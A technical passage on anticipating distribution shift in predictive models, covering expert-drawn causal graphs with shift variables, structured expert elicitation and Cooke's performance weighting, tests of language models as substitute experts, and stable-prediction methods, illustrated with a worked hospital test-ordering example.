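Much of this work is about transferring treatment effects from one population to another. In *Variable selection for transportability* (2019), for example, the graph shows which characteristics matter when applying the results of a Finnish study to people in the United States. The diagrams also work for prediction. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), Pearl and Bareinboim discussed in 2011 how to use them to transfer a classifier to a new setting.

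The wording of the questions can change the graph. If the analyst asks whether testing is more common at the new hospital, a doctor will correctly answer yes, and the analyst may draw an arrow from the shift variable to O. But testing could be more common only because more patients are ill. It is better to ask whether doctors there would order the test equally often for equally ill patients.

In the hospital example, it also helps to separate the doctor's decision to order the test (O) from the order that appears in the record (R). The graph is then Y → O → R, and the analyst has three mechanisms to ask about.

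| Mechanism | Question for the new hospital | Invented answer | Shift variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is (Y) | Do you expect more or less of this disease among your patients than the training hospital had? | Public health staff: no | No |
| How illness affects ordering (O) | For equally ill patients, do doctors here order the test as often? | Ward doctor: no, it joined the admission panel last spring | Yes |
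| How orders reach the record (R) | Does the record ever show orders that no doctor made, or miss real ones? | Data engineer: no | No |

These answers narrow down what the order records can mean. Prevalence stays at 20%, so 200 of every 1,000 patients are sick. If adding the test to the panel can only increase testing, at least 160 of those 200 are still tested. The records show 500 tests per 1,000 patients, so between 160 and 200 of the 500 tested patients are sick, or 32% to 40%. Before the experts answered, the records were also compatible with 80%. Narrowing the range further requires knowing how many sick patients the panel catches that doctors used to miss, which an arrow in the graph doesn't show.

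If the public health staff had been unsure about an outbreak, the shift variable would also have to point at Y, and much of this gain would disappear. An answer of "I don't know" should count as a yes, for the same reason that the pain researchers kept doubtful arrows. This makes the graph less informative, so it is worth finding someone who does know.

### How far people agree

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, tested 20 participants on the Asia network, a well-known teaching example. It has eight variables and eight arrows, which connect smoking and a visit to Asia with lung diseases and their symptoms. Participants read descriptions of the variables and judged the variables in pairs, without seeing the arrows. Some gave confident answers to almost every question, while the confidence of others varied widely. Participants broadly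 agreed on some pairs but not on others. The published plots show the strength of the answers without their direction, so they show how confidence differed, but not how often participants were right.

Participants in the study were asked whether there is a direct arrow between two variables, and how strongly they believe, on a scale from −10 to 10, that one variable is upstream of the other, either directly or through intermediate steps. In the Asia network, for instance, smoking is upstream of shortness of breath but has no direct arrow to it. Lin and colleagues argue that upstream questions work better with unreliable experts, because contradictory answers are easier to spot, but these questions reveal less about individual arrows.

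Errors can also arise when researchers turn what people say into a graph. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes a study in which people explained in full sentences why inflation had risen, and two research assistants independently turned each answer into a graph. When one assistant drew a particular arrow, the other drew it 77% of the time. They produced identical graphs for 51% of answers. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time.

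Part of that disagreement must come from vague answers, and an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which the assistants could not do. Still, an analyst who draws a graph from interview transcripts is doing much the same job as the assistants. Reading the graph back to the expert, arrow by arrow, is a precaution that takes little effort.

Graphs that participants draw themselves may also be unreliable. In another experiment in the review, people observed three variables over 100 rounds, then estimated how each would respond to changes in the others and drew a graph. Their estimates predicted their later choices well, but their drawings predicted neither the choices nor the estimates. The participants were not specialists with years of experience, so the result may not carry over to doctors drawing a graph of their own ward. Still, it suggests asking experts what would happen if a variable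 changed, as well as asking them to approve a diagram.

### Pooling many people's answers

An analyst can build one graph per expert and combine the graphs, or pool the experts' answers to each question. Lin and colleagues think that pooling by question makes better use of people who know only part of the system, such as a lung specialist who knows about smoking but not about diseases linked to travel. In a simulation with 37 variables and five artificial experts (one good, three moderate and one poor), giving more weight to the accurate experts recovered the true order of causes more clearly than simple averaging did. In practice, the analyst would first have to find out who is accurate, perhaps by including questions with known answers.

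Neither method corrects a mistake that all the experts share. Averaging is also a poor way to decide which variables the shift variable should point to, because nineteen doctors who have noticed no change would outvote the one data engineer who knows about the software-generated orders described earlier. One well-founded report of a change should be enough to add the arrow.

### Which mistakes matter for prediction

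People often draw indirect effects as direct ones. In experiments that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, participants who learned that X causes Y and Y causes Z frequently believed that X also caused Z directly. This mistake is fairly harmless for prediction under shift. An extra arrow only removes an assumption, so any relationship that is stable according to the graph with the extra arrow is also stable in reality, as long as the rest of the graph is right. The analyst may, however, be more cautious than necessary.

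Leaving out the intermediate step can do more damage. Suppose the disease causes symptoms, and doctors order the test because of the symptoms. If a milder form of the disease arrives, fewer sick patients will be tested even if doctors order tests as before. If the graph omits symptoms, the analyst will ask only whether doctors have changed how they order tests, learn that they have not, and wrongly conclude that 80% of sick patients are still tested.

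A causal graph cannot contain feedback loops, so analysts usually draw the same variable at several times. For example, disease on admission leads to a test, the test to treatment, and treatment to disease a week later. Mascaro and colleagues wanted a simpler graph and kept one direction for each two-way link, choosing the initial influence, the faster one or the stronger one. For a predictive model, this choice can determine which relationship appears stable. In the hospital example, an analyst who drew the arrow from O to Y and pointed the shift variable at O would conclude that a tested patient's 50% risk holds everywhere.

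Omitting a common cause is the classic error when estimating an effect. It does no harm to prediction in an unchanged setting, because the model can use an association whatever its origin. Under shift, however, it can make an unstable relationship look stable. In the earlier lung cancer example, smoking is a common cause of cancer and aspirin prescriptions. If the experts leave smoking out, the graph implies that the chance of cancer, given a patient's chest pain and aspirin use, is the same at every hospital. That chance actually depends on prescribing habits, because an aspirin prescription is a warning sign of cancer where doctors give aspirin mainly to smokers, but not where they give it to nearly everyone.

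A missing arrow from the shift variable has a similar effect, and drawing the other arrows carefully does not make up for it. Participants with limited time therefore do better to look for common causes and possible changes than to debate whether an effect is direct.

### Language models as substitute experts

For one project, 126 hours is a lot of time to ask of busy experts. Large language models, trained on text that includes medical papers, can produce a graph in seconds.

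Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to draw graphs for a study of whether statins prevent cardiovascular disease. They used several styles of prompt to obtain 15 graphs, then compared the variables in each with seven factors based on a standard risk score. Seven of the graphs included six of the factors, and none of the 15 included race. One graph contained a loop, and in one run, 4 of the 10 sources the model cited did not exist. The topic is among the most heavily studied in medicine, so these models would probably have done worse on a less familiar one, but both models are now old.

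In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten language models, including some from late 2025, could reconstruct causal diagrams from the text of research papers. They used 292 papers and removed the causal diagram from each. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average F1 score, 0.535, followed by GPT 5.2 with 0.510 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.501. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, scored the reconstructions.

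The errors were mostly omissions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.853 for precision on arrows, so the paper or its diagram supported most of the arrows it drew, but its recall was only 0.305, so it missed most of the published ones. A perfect score was probably impossible, since about 12% of the variables in the diagrams never appear in the text, and newer models may do better. Omissions are a problem here because leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. This suggests using a language model's graph to propose arrows for experts to consider, but not to justify deleting any.

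People can also find a language model's graph convincing even if it is wrong. Constantinou and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo only the names of the variables in five published graphs, on subjects from football to childhood diarrhoea. Questionnaire respondents rated its graphs as slightly more accurate than those of human experts, and far more accurate than graphs that algorithms had learned from data. The respondents judged whether the arrows looked sensible but did not test them.

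Published graphs may be in a model's training data, which is a problem for all such tests. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) checked this by asking gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to recite well-known networks. The model reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly, leaving out one variable, so comparisons between people and language models on that network are suspect. For another network it listed the right number of arrows, 15, but only two were correct. For a third it got none right, and for a fourth it returned an empty list.

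The evidence on other graphs is mixed. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) ran similar tests on widely used graphs and concluded that the results cast doubt on the graphs' validity. *DMCD* (2026) asked its model to complete sentences from the original papers and to identify where each dataset came from, and found no sign that the model had memorised the graphs it was tested on. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) prevents a model from recalling whole graphs by assembling new ones from many separate cause-and-effect claims, although the model may still remember individual claims.

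A model's memory of published causal graphs is no drawback if the graph someone needs is already in a textbook. But a high score on published graphs is weak evidence of how well the model would graph the workings of a particular hospital, because nobody has published that graph.

### Asking a language model what may change

None of these tests has a language model predict which mechanisms will differ in a new setting. The closest work uses language models for related tasks. In *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (2024), a language model suggests why the data-generating process has changed and proposes a remedy, but only after a predictive model's performance has dropped. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses a language model's general knowledge to correct for training data that do not represent the population. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*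 (2026), a language model repeatedly guesses how strongly each input affects the outcome, and the fitted model is pulled towards those guesses. In both 2026 papers, the language model supplies knowledge of what is typical rather than predictions of what will change.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests anticipation more directly, though in business. Language models ran a simulated company for 132 months, and conditions worsened between about months 40 and 60. The human baseline built up more than $150 million in cash beforehand. Among the language models, only Qwen3.5-9B built a comparable reserve, of about $100 million, and most stayed near the $15 million they started with. But the test measured only whether the models prepared for a downturn, and a model might be able to name a risk without acting on it.

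Even a much better language model would lack the information that a particular hospital added a test to its admission panel last spring, unless someone provided it or gave the model access to the hospital's documents. The model could have learned that hospitals often make such changes, so it is reasonable to use it to draft questions for the ward doctor and the data engineer, who would still have to answer them.

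## How are beliefs about the size of a change turned into numbers, and how accurate are they?

The causal graph shows that the new hospital orders the test differently, but not by how much, and the size of the model's error depends on that amount. Suppose prevalence is still 20% and doctors still test 80% of sick patients. If the hospital tests 25% of its healthy patients, 44% of tested patients will have the disease. If it tests 60% of them, only 25% will. The model's estimate of 50% is slightly too high in the first case and twice the true figure in the second.

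Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for turning experts' beliefs about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, review its use in decisions about which treatments a health system should pay for. They count a method as structured only if the organisers prepare a protocol in advance and follow it.

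A protocol is meant to limit some biases in experts' estimates. Anchoring means starting from a number already in mind and adjusting it too little, and the training hospital's 20% is an obvious anchor. Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a doctor who ordered the test for everyone last week may overestimate how often colleagues do. Motives can also bias estimates. For example, the manager who added the test to the admission panel may want to believe that staff follow it.

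### Choosing a quantity that experts can picture

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest describing a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that is possible in principle but perhaps not in practice. In the hospital example, the analyst might ask, "Think of the next 1,000 patients admitted here who turn out not to have this disease. For how many will a doctor order the test?" This wording makes clear that "healthy" means free of this disease and that orders generated by software do not count. Trying the question on a colleague who will not take part can also help.

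Some quantities change together, so asking about each separately could produce combinations that make no sense. For example, if the panel leads doctors to test many more healthy patients, they will also test some sick patients they used to miss. An alternative is to ask how often staff follow the panel for patients they would not otherwise have tested. If the answer is half the time, whether or not the patient is sick, testing rises from 20% to 60% among healthy patients and from 80% to 90% among sick ones. For simplicity, the example below holds the rate among the sick at 80%.

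### From three percentiles to a distribution

A common approach is to ask experts for percentiles. The expert sees a 1 in 20 chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an even chance that it is below the 50th, and a 1 in 20 chance that it is above the 95th. All five protocols that Soares and colleagues compare recommend asking for the lower and upper limits first, to reduce bias.

Some people find percentiles difficult, so the analyst can instead divide the scale into intervals, such as 20–30% and 30–40%, and ask the expert to distribute 20 chips among them. Each chip represents a 5% probability.

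Suppose the new hospital's order records have not yet arrived, and its experts estimate the share of healthy patients tested as 0.25, 0.425 and 0.60 at the three percentiles. To compare these figures with the training hospital's 0.20, the analyst converts each share p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The middle estimate gives ln(0.425/0.575) = −0.302, and the training hospital's share gives ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386, so the change in log-odds is −0.302 − (−1.386) = 1.084.

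| | Training hospital | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of healthy patients tested | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.60 |
| Odds | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.739 | 1.500 |
| Log-odds | −1.386 | −1.099 | −0.302 | 0.405 |
| Change in log-odds | 0 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 1.79 |
| Share of the tested who are sick | 50% | 44% | 32% | 25% |

Log-odds are useful because any change in them gives a share between 0% and 100%, whereas adding percentage points can push a share above 100%. They are also convenient for stress tests.

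Three percentiles do not fully specify a distribution, so the analyst may fit a curve to them. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. A normal curve that matches the outer two values has a mean of (0.29 + 1.79)/2 = 1.04 and a standard deviation of (1.79 − 0.29)/(2 × 1.645) = 0.46. Its middle value corresponds to testing 41% of healthy patients, slightly below the experts' 42.5%. The curve also implies about a two-in-three chance that the true share lies between 31% and 52%. The experts never said this, so the analyst should ask whether they agree and let them revise their answers.

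### Combining several experts

The figures above are for the group as a whole, but its members may disagree. Suppose one doctor gives a 90% range of 20–30% and another gives 60–70%. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits gives 40–50%, which is as narrow as either doctor's range but which both consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities, with half the total probability coming from each doctor's distribution.

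The choice between averaging experts' percentiles and averaging their probabilities has a large effect in practice. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the two methods in 49 elicitation studies that included questions with known answers. The averaged percentiles failed a statistical test of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies, while the equally weighted average of probabilities failed in only 2.

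It may be more useful to find out why the doctors disagree. Perhaps one works nights, when staff are too busy to follow the panel, and the other works days. After hearing each other's reasons, both might give a wider range somewhere between their first answers. The main protocols differ in how much discussion they allow.

| Protocol | How experts answer | How the answers become one distribution | Drawback |
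|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) | Alone, then together with a facilitator | The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe | Seeking agreement can hide uncertainty |
| Modified Delphi | Alone, in several rounds, with anonymous summaries between them | An average after a fixed number of rounds, in the version for probabilities | Experts cannot question each other |
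| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Alone, usually with a discussion before a second set of private answers | An average, sometimes weighted | Little guidance on fitting distributions |
| Cooke's classical model | Alone, including questions with known answers | An average weighted by performance on those questions | Good test questions can be hard to find |
| Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol | Alone | Usually an equally weighted average | Experts usually cannot correct each other's misunderstandings |

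Soares and colleagues do not name a best protocol, but they suggest discussion when little is known about a quantity and the MRC protocol when time is short. They warn against seeking consensus when the aim is to capture how uncertain people are. For anticipating shift, a sensible compromise is for experts to discuss the facts and then answer privately, as in IDEA, because a dissenting expert may have noticed something important.

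*STEER* (Jankovic, Horscroft and colleagues, 2025) presents free resources that make expert elicitation in healthcare easier to organise. The University of York hosts the resources, which include an overview and a practical guide. They closely follow the MRC protocol set out in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021). The review *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* describes an appraisal for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, in which the organisers used STEER and gave experts a practice question. It was the only one of the four NICE appraisals in the review to report training its experts.

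Everyday practice is often less formal. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE from 2018 and 2019. Experts supplied estimates for 23 of them, but only 4 gave specific details of how the estimates were obtained, such as a questionnaire or transcript.

### Weighting experts by their performance

In Cooke's classical model, the analyst adds "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. At the new hospital, these might be about how much testing rose when other hospitals added tests to their admission panels. Analysts usually ask ten seed questions. More would take more of the experts' time, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that good performance probably requires more than ten.

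The scoring, set out in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, starts by counting where the true answers fall. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. With N questions, expected shares p₁ to p₄ and observed shares s₁ to s₄, the analyst calculates:

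2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

This measure is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance, calculated by comparing the measure with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could do well on this score with very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures how informative the answers are. The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one covering all the values under consideration. For the range of 0.25, 0.425 and 0.60, against a flat distribution from 0 to 1, it is:

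0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.175) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.175) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.67

In each term, the first number is the expert's probability for an interval and the last is the interval's width. An expert who gave 0.34, 0.425 and 0.51, a range about half as wide, would score 1.29.

Suppose two doctors answer ten seed questions. Doctor A's ranges are typically as wide as the first range above, and Doctor B's are as narrow as the second.

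| | Expected | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information | | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Accuracy × information | | 0.55 | 0.002 |

Doctor B's 90% ranges contain only 4 of the 10 true answers. Each doctor's weight is proportional to the number in the last row, so Doctor A gets more than 99% of the total weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy, because accuracy scores vary far more between experts than information scores do.

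The analyst also sets a cut-off for accuracy and gives no weight to experts who score below it. With a cut-off, experts who answer many questions can expect the best score only by stating what they really believe. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the highest score on the seed questions.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that, in a simulation with eight experts and 20 questions, this procedure gave almost all the weight to one or two experts. The paper also corrects the accuracy score for seed questions whose answers are related. For example, testing rates at ten hospitals that all responded to the same guideline are not ten independent tests of a doctor's judgement. The correction lets the score be interpreted as a probability again, but does not necessarily produce better weights.

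These weights should affect only the estimated size of a change, because an expert with a low score, such as a data engineer who is poor at giving percentiles, may still be right that something has changed.

### A precedent from medical research

Researchers who combine medical studies already ask experts how much a change of setting matters. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) examined whether a routine injection during pregnancy prevents Rhesus-negative women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. It used eight studies, many of which differed from the planned British programme. For example, women in a Swedish study received one larger dose rather than the two smaller ones planned in Britain.

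Turner and colleagues separate internal bias, which comes from flaws in how a study was done, from external bias, which comes from differences between the study and the target setting. To tell them apart, they write a short description of an ideal version of each study, with the same patients and treatment but no flaws. Internal bias comes from differences between the real study and this ideal version, and external bias from differences between the ideal version and the British programme. External bias is much like the effect of a distribution shift on a model.

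Four assessors read the studies, discussed them and agreed on a checklist of possible biases. Each assessor then privately marked a 67% range for the effect of each bias, meaning they thought the true effect was twice as likely to lie inside the range as outside it. Turner and colleagues preferred this to a wider range because people tend to judge moderate levels of certainty better than high ones.

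The analyst converts each range into a mean and a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, then adds the resulting variance to the study's own. For example, if a treatment has no effect and ten patients in each group of a trial have a rare outcome, the variance of the log odds ratio is about 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. An assessor who thinks a bias could plausibly multiply the risk by anything from 0.7 to 1/0.7 adds a variance of (ln 0.7)² = 0.127. The total is 0.327, the same as for an unbiased trial with about six events in each group.

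Before adjustment, the eight studies together gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46), where a value below 1 means that the injection helps. Adjusting for all the biases changed the estimate only slightly, to 0.25 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), but almost tripled its variance. The treatment still appeared to work, and the researchers did not have to discard the less relevant studies.

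The four assessors' judgements, used separately, gave similar odds ratios of 0.25 to 0.31. This agreement is reassuring, although all four helped write the paper. The elicitation took about an hour per study, plus at least an hour of preparation, and filling in the checklist took one person at least three hours.

Later projects divided the work by expertise. In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, four assessors with quantitative expertise judged internal bias, and four others who knew the treatment judged external bias. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* used a similar arrangement to study diet and body fat. In that project, an assessor who thought a study of adults revealed nothing about children could give a range so wide that the study would barely influence the result. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues,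 2019) combines assessors' opinions with data on how much similar flaws have distorted other trials.

Judging bias this way appears to be difficult. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* gave assessors pairs of trials that differed greatly in bias according to a statistical model. The assessors judged the two trials equally biased in 68% of pairs. When they chose one as more biased, they agreed with the model 79% of the time on two types of flaw, but only 59% and 56% of the time on two others. Guessing would give 50%. The model may also be wrong. All four flaws are sources of internal bias, so the study does not show how well clinicians judge differences between settings.

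### How accurate are experts' ranges?

The largest body of evidence comes from studies that used Cooke's method. Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 of these studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions on subjects from volcanoes to hospital infections. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level, whereas only about 5% would fail if all the experts' percentiles were right.

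The usual problem was overconfidence. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 individual answers from the same studies and found that the true value fell far too often in the extremes of the experts' distributions. Ranges that were too wide were relatively rare.

Experts in the same field also tend to make similar errors. In a study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. For one question, the truth was at or above the 95th percentile of 18 experts' distributions. Nane and Cooke found that the question accounted for 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while the expert accounted for less than 2%. Asking more doctors at the new hospital may therefore add less than asking someone in a different job.

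Even so, some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy score would have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Reputation does not reliably identify the better experts. Burgman and McBride found that experts agreed about which of their colleagues were best, but that these rankings poorly predicted who answered questions accurately.

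Cooke and colleagues also set performance weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke invented the method and took part in these analyses, but the data are public.

The gain from performance weights came from narrower distributions rather than better accuracy. On the new questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Perfect percentiles would average 0.5. When preparing a model for plausible changes, missing a large change is usually worse than planning for too many, so equal weights are reasonable for a hospital that cannot find ten good seed questions.

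Experts' best guesses are even less trustworthy than their ranges. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, while the true number was 200. The median of their combined distribution was much closer. Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from using the median of the equally weighted combined distribution. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that a few of these errors are so extreme that an average may not converge as more experts are added.

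Widening an overconfident range equally on both sides can be a mistake, because experts can be right about the direction of a change and badly wrong about its size. Suppose the hospital experts' range of 25–60% really has only a 50% chance of containing the truth. With the same type of curve, a true 90% range would run from about 10% to 82%. The low end would mean that healthy patients are tested less often than the 20% at the training hospital, which is hard to believe if the new hospital has just added the test to its admission panel. It makes more sense to widen the range mostly upwards, after asking what could make testing even more common.

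### When people know something the model does not

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema on most Friday nights. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction for this Friday, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include. Adding a test to the admission panel is the same kind of exception. But Meehl later warned, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians tend to see too many such exceptions.

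Company staff often adjust a computer's sales forecast when they know about something like a coming promotion. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

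A plausible explanation is that people make large adjustments when they know of a specific event, and small ones when they only feel that the number is wrong. This suggests asking hospital experts to name the event behind any change they expect, such as a new panel, analyser or guideline. If they cannot name one, the training hospital's figure is probably the better estimate. But sales forecasts differ from testing rates, and sales staff get regular feedback that ward doctors rarely get.

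In four studies from Cooke's collection that are closer to medicine, small panels in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom estimated future rates of antibiotic resistance, which change over time and differ between countries. Soares and colleagues describe an elicitation of this kind that used ten past resistance rates as its seed questions. With equal weights, the French, Italian and British panels passed the accuracy test at the 5% level, with scores of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.13. The Spanish panel scored about 0.00001, and performance weights raised this only to 0.00004 because all its members were poorly calibrated.

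Resistance rates differ from a change in how illness leads doctors to order a test, and none of the studies described here asked experts how such a mechanism would differ in a new setting and then checked their answers. A hospital could easily do this by recording its experts' range before the model goes into use. If confirmed diagnoses later show that the true rate among healthy patients is 42.5%, as in the earlier example of wider testing, the experts' middle estimate was exactly right. One accurate estimate could be luck, but keeping the same record for twenty changes would show whether the hospital's experts are overconfident.

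## Which predictions does the causal graph say will survive?

Once the shift variables are in the graph, an analyst can check on paper whether a model's predictions should still hold in a new setting. A prediction is stable if, given the model's inputs, the outcome is independent of every shift variable. In symbols, P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is the inputs and S is the shift variables. For example, if we already know a patient's inputs, learning which hospital the patient is in would not change the probability of disease.

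### Open and closed paths

Two variables can be related only if an open path connects them. A path is a series of arrows joined end to end, whichever way they point. Whether it is open depends on which variables along it are inputs, because predicting from an input means comparing patients with the same value of that input. A path can pass through a middle variable, B, in three patterns.

| Pattern | Example | If B is not an input | If B is an input |
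|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | Setting → patients' age → disease | Open | Closed |
| Common cause: A ← B → C | Aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer | Open | Closed |
| Common effect: A → B ← C | Disease → test order ← hospital policy | Closed | Open |

A longer path is open only if every intermediate variable leaves it open. When B is a common effect, an input that is an effect of B also opens the path through B, because it carries information about B.

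The common effect is the least intuitive pattern. A hospital's testing policy doesn't affect how many of its patients are ill, but policy and illness are related among patients who get the test, because a test order is a stronger sign of illness where doctors test sparingly. In the hospital example, 50% of tested patients are sick at the training hospital, but only 32% are sick under wider testing. The earlier link between asthma and heart failure arose the same way, with admission as the common effect.

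In a covariate shift, the path runs from the shift variable through the inputs to the outcome, so conditioning on those inputs blocks it. In a label shift, the shift variable points directly at the outcome, so no choice of inputs can block the path and make the prediction stable.

In the lung cancer example of Subbaswamy and colleagues, aspirin prescribing differs between hospitals and the records omit smoking. One path in the graph runs from the shift variable to aspirin, back to smoking, and on to cancer. Aspirin is a common effect of the shift variable and smoking, so using it as an input opens the path. Using chest pain also opens the path, because aspirin affects pain. Predictions that use either input, or both, are therefore unstable.

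If the hospital recorded smoking, a model could use all three inputs safely. Smoking would close the path just described, and aspirin would close the other, which runs through aspirin and pain to cancer. Collecting one more variable may therefore be the best remedy. *Counterfactual Normalization* supports this with a simulation in which a model that could use the normally hidden common cause had the same error however much prescribing changed.

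### Dropping unstable inputs

The simplest remedy is to drop every input that opens a path to a shift variable. *Counterfactual Normalization* starts with all the inputs and removes those with unstable paths, shortest paths first. It then checks whether any removed input can be added back, because removing one input sometimes closes a path that made another unstable.

In the lung cancer graph, this leaves no inputs, so every patient gets the average risk. The same happens in the hospital example, where the prediction without the order O is 20% for everyone. That is right on average at the new hospital, where prevalence has not changed, but it does not help a doctor decide which patients are ill.

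### Keeping part of an input

Chest pain is an unstable input because it partly depends on whether the patient took aspirin. The pain a patient would have had without aspirin depends on cancer but not on prescribing, so it would be a stable input. *Counterfactual Normalization* estimates such values, called counterfactual variables. If aspirin lowers pain by 3 points on a 10-point scale, a patient who takes aspirin and reports pain of 4 gets an adjusted score of 7.

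To make the adjustment, the analyst fits an equation for pain to the training data and subtracts aspirin's estimated effect. The method assumes that effects add up without interacting, so aspirin must relieve pain equally in people with and without cancer. If aspirin barely relieves cancer pain, the adjusted scores will be wrong.

The researchers tested the method on simulated hospitals and on the records of 27,633 real patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. A domain expert helped draw the graph for the real data. The researchers then created a shift by removing from the training data 90% of the treated patients who didn't have sepsis, which made treatment look like a stronger sign of sepsis than it was. The table below gives the results for the sepsis data as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more cases with fewer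 false alarms.

| Test | Model | Data like the training data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hospitals (area under the ROC curve) | Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| | With adjusted input | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sepsis records (area under the precision-recall curve) | Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| | With adjusted input | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the sepsis records, the adjusted model was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary model in familiar conditions but did better after the change. However, the researchers made exactly the change their graph anticipated, so this result does not show what happens when experts misjudge what will change. Poor adjustments can also make the method worse than the ordinary model, as happened in the simulation when the researchers added enough random error to the adjusted values.

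### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed another way to keep useful information, which avoids the assumption that effects add up. Imagine that someone set each patient's aspirin use directly, instead of leaving it to doctors. This is an intervention, written do(A), and it deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the shift variable. The surgery estimator predicts cancer, T, from chest pain, C, in this imaginary world:

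P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results for cancer and no cancer to add up to 100%. The calculation starts with the overall risk of cancer, then updates it based on how likely this much pain is with and without cancer, given the patient's aspirin use. Aspirin use still helps to interpret the pain, but is no longer treated as evidence that the patient smokes.

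In the hospital example, suppose the test is positive for 90% of the sick patients who take it and negative for 90% of the healthy ones. The result, L, depends on the disease and on whether a doctor ordered the test. At the training hospital, 144 of the 160 sick patients who get the test are positive, as are 16 of the 160 healthy ones. The ordinary model therefore gives a patient with a positive result a 90% chance of disease.

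Dropping O from this model would not make it stable, because a result still shows that someone ordered the test. The surgery estimator uses the test's result but not the fact that it was ordered. For a positive result, it gives disease a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and no disease a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the chance of disease is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

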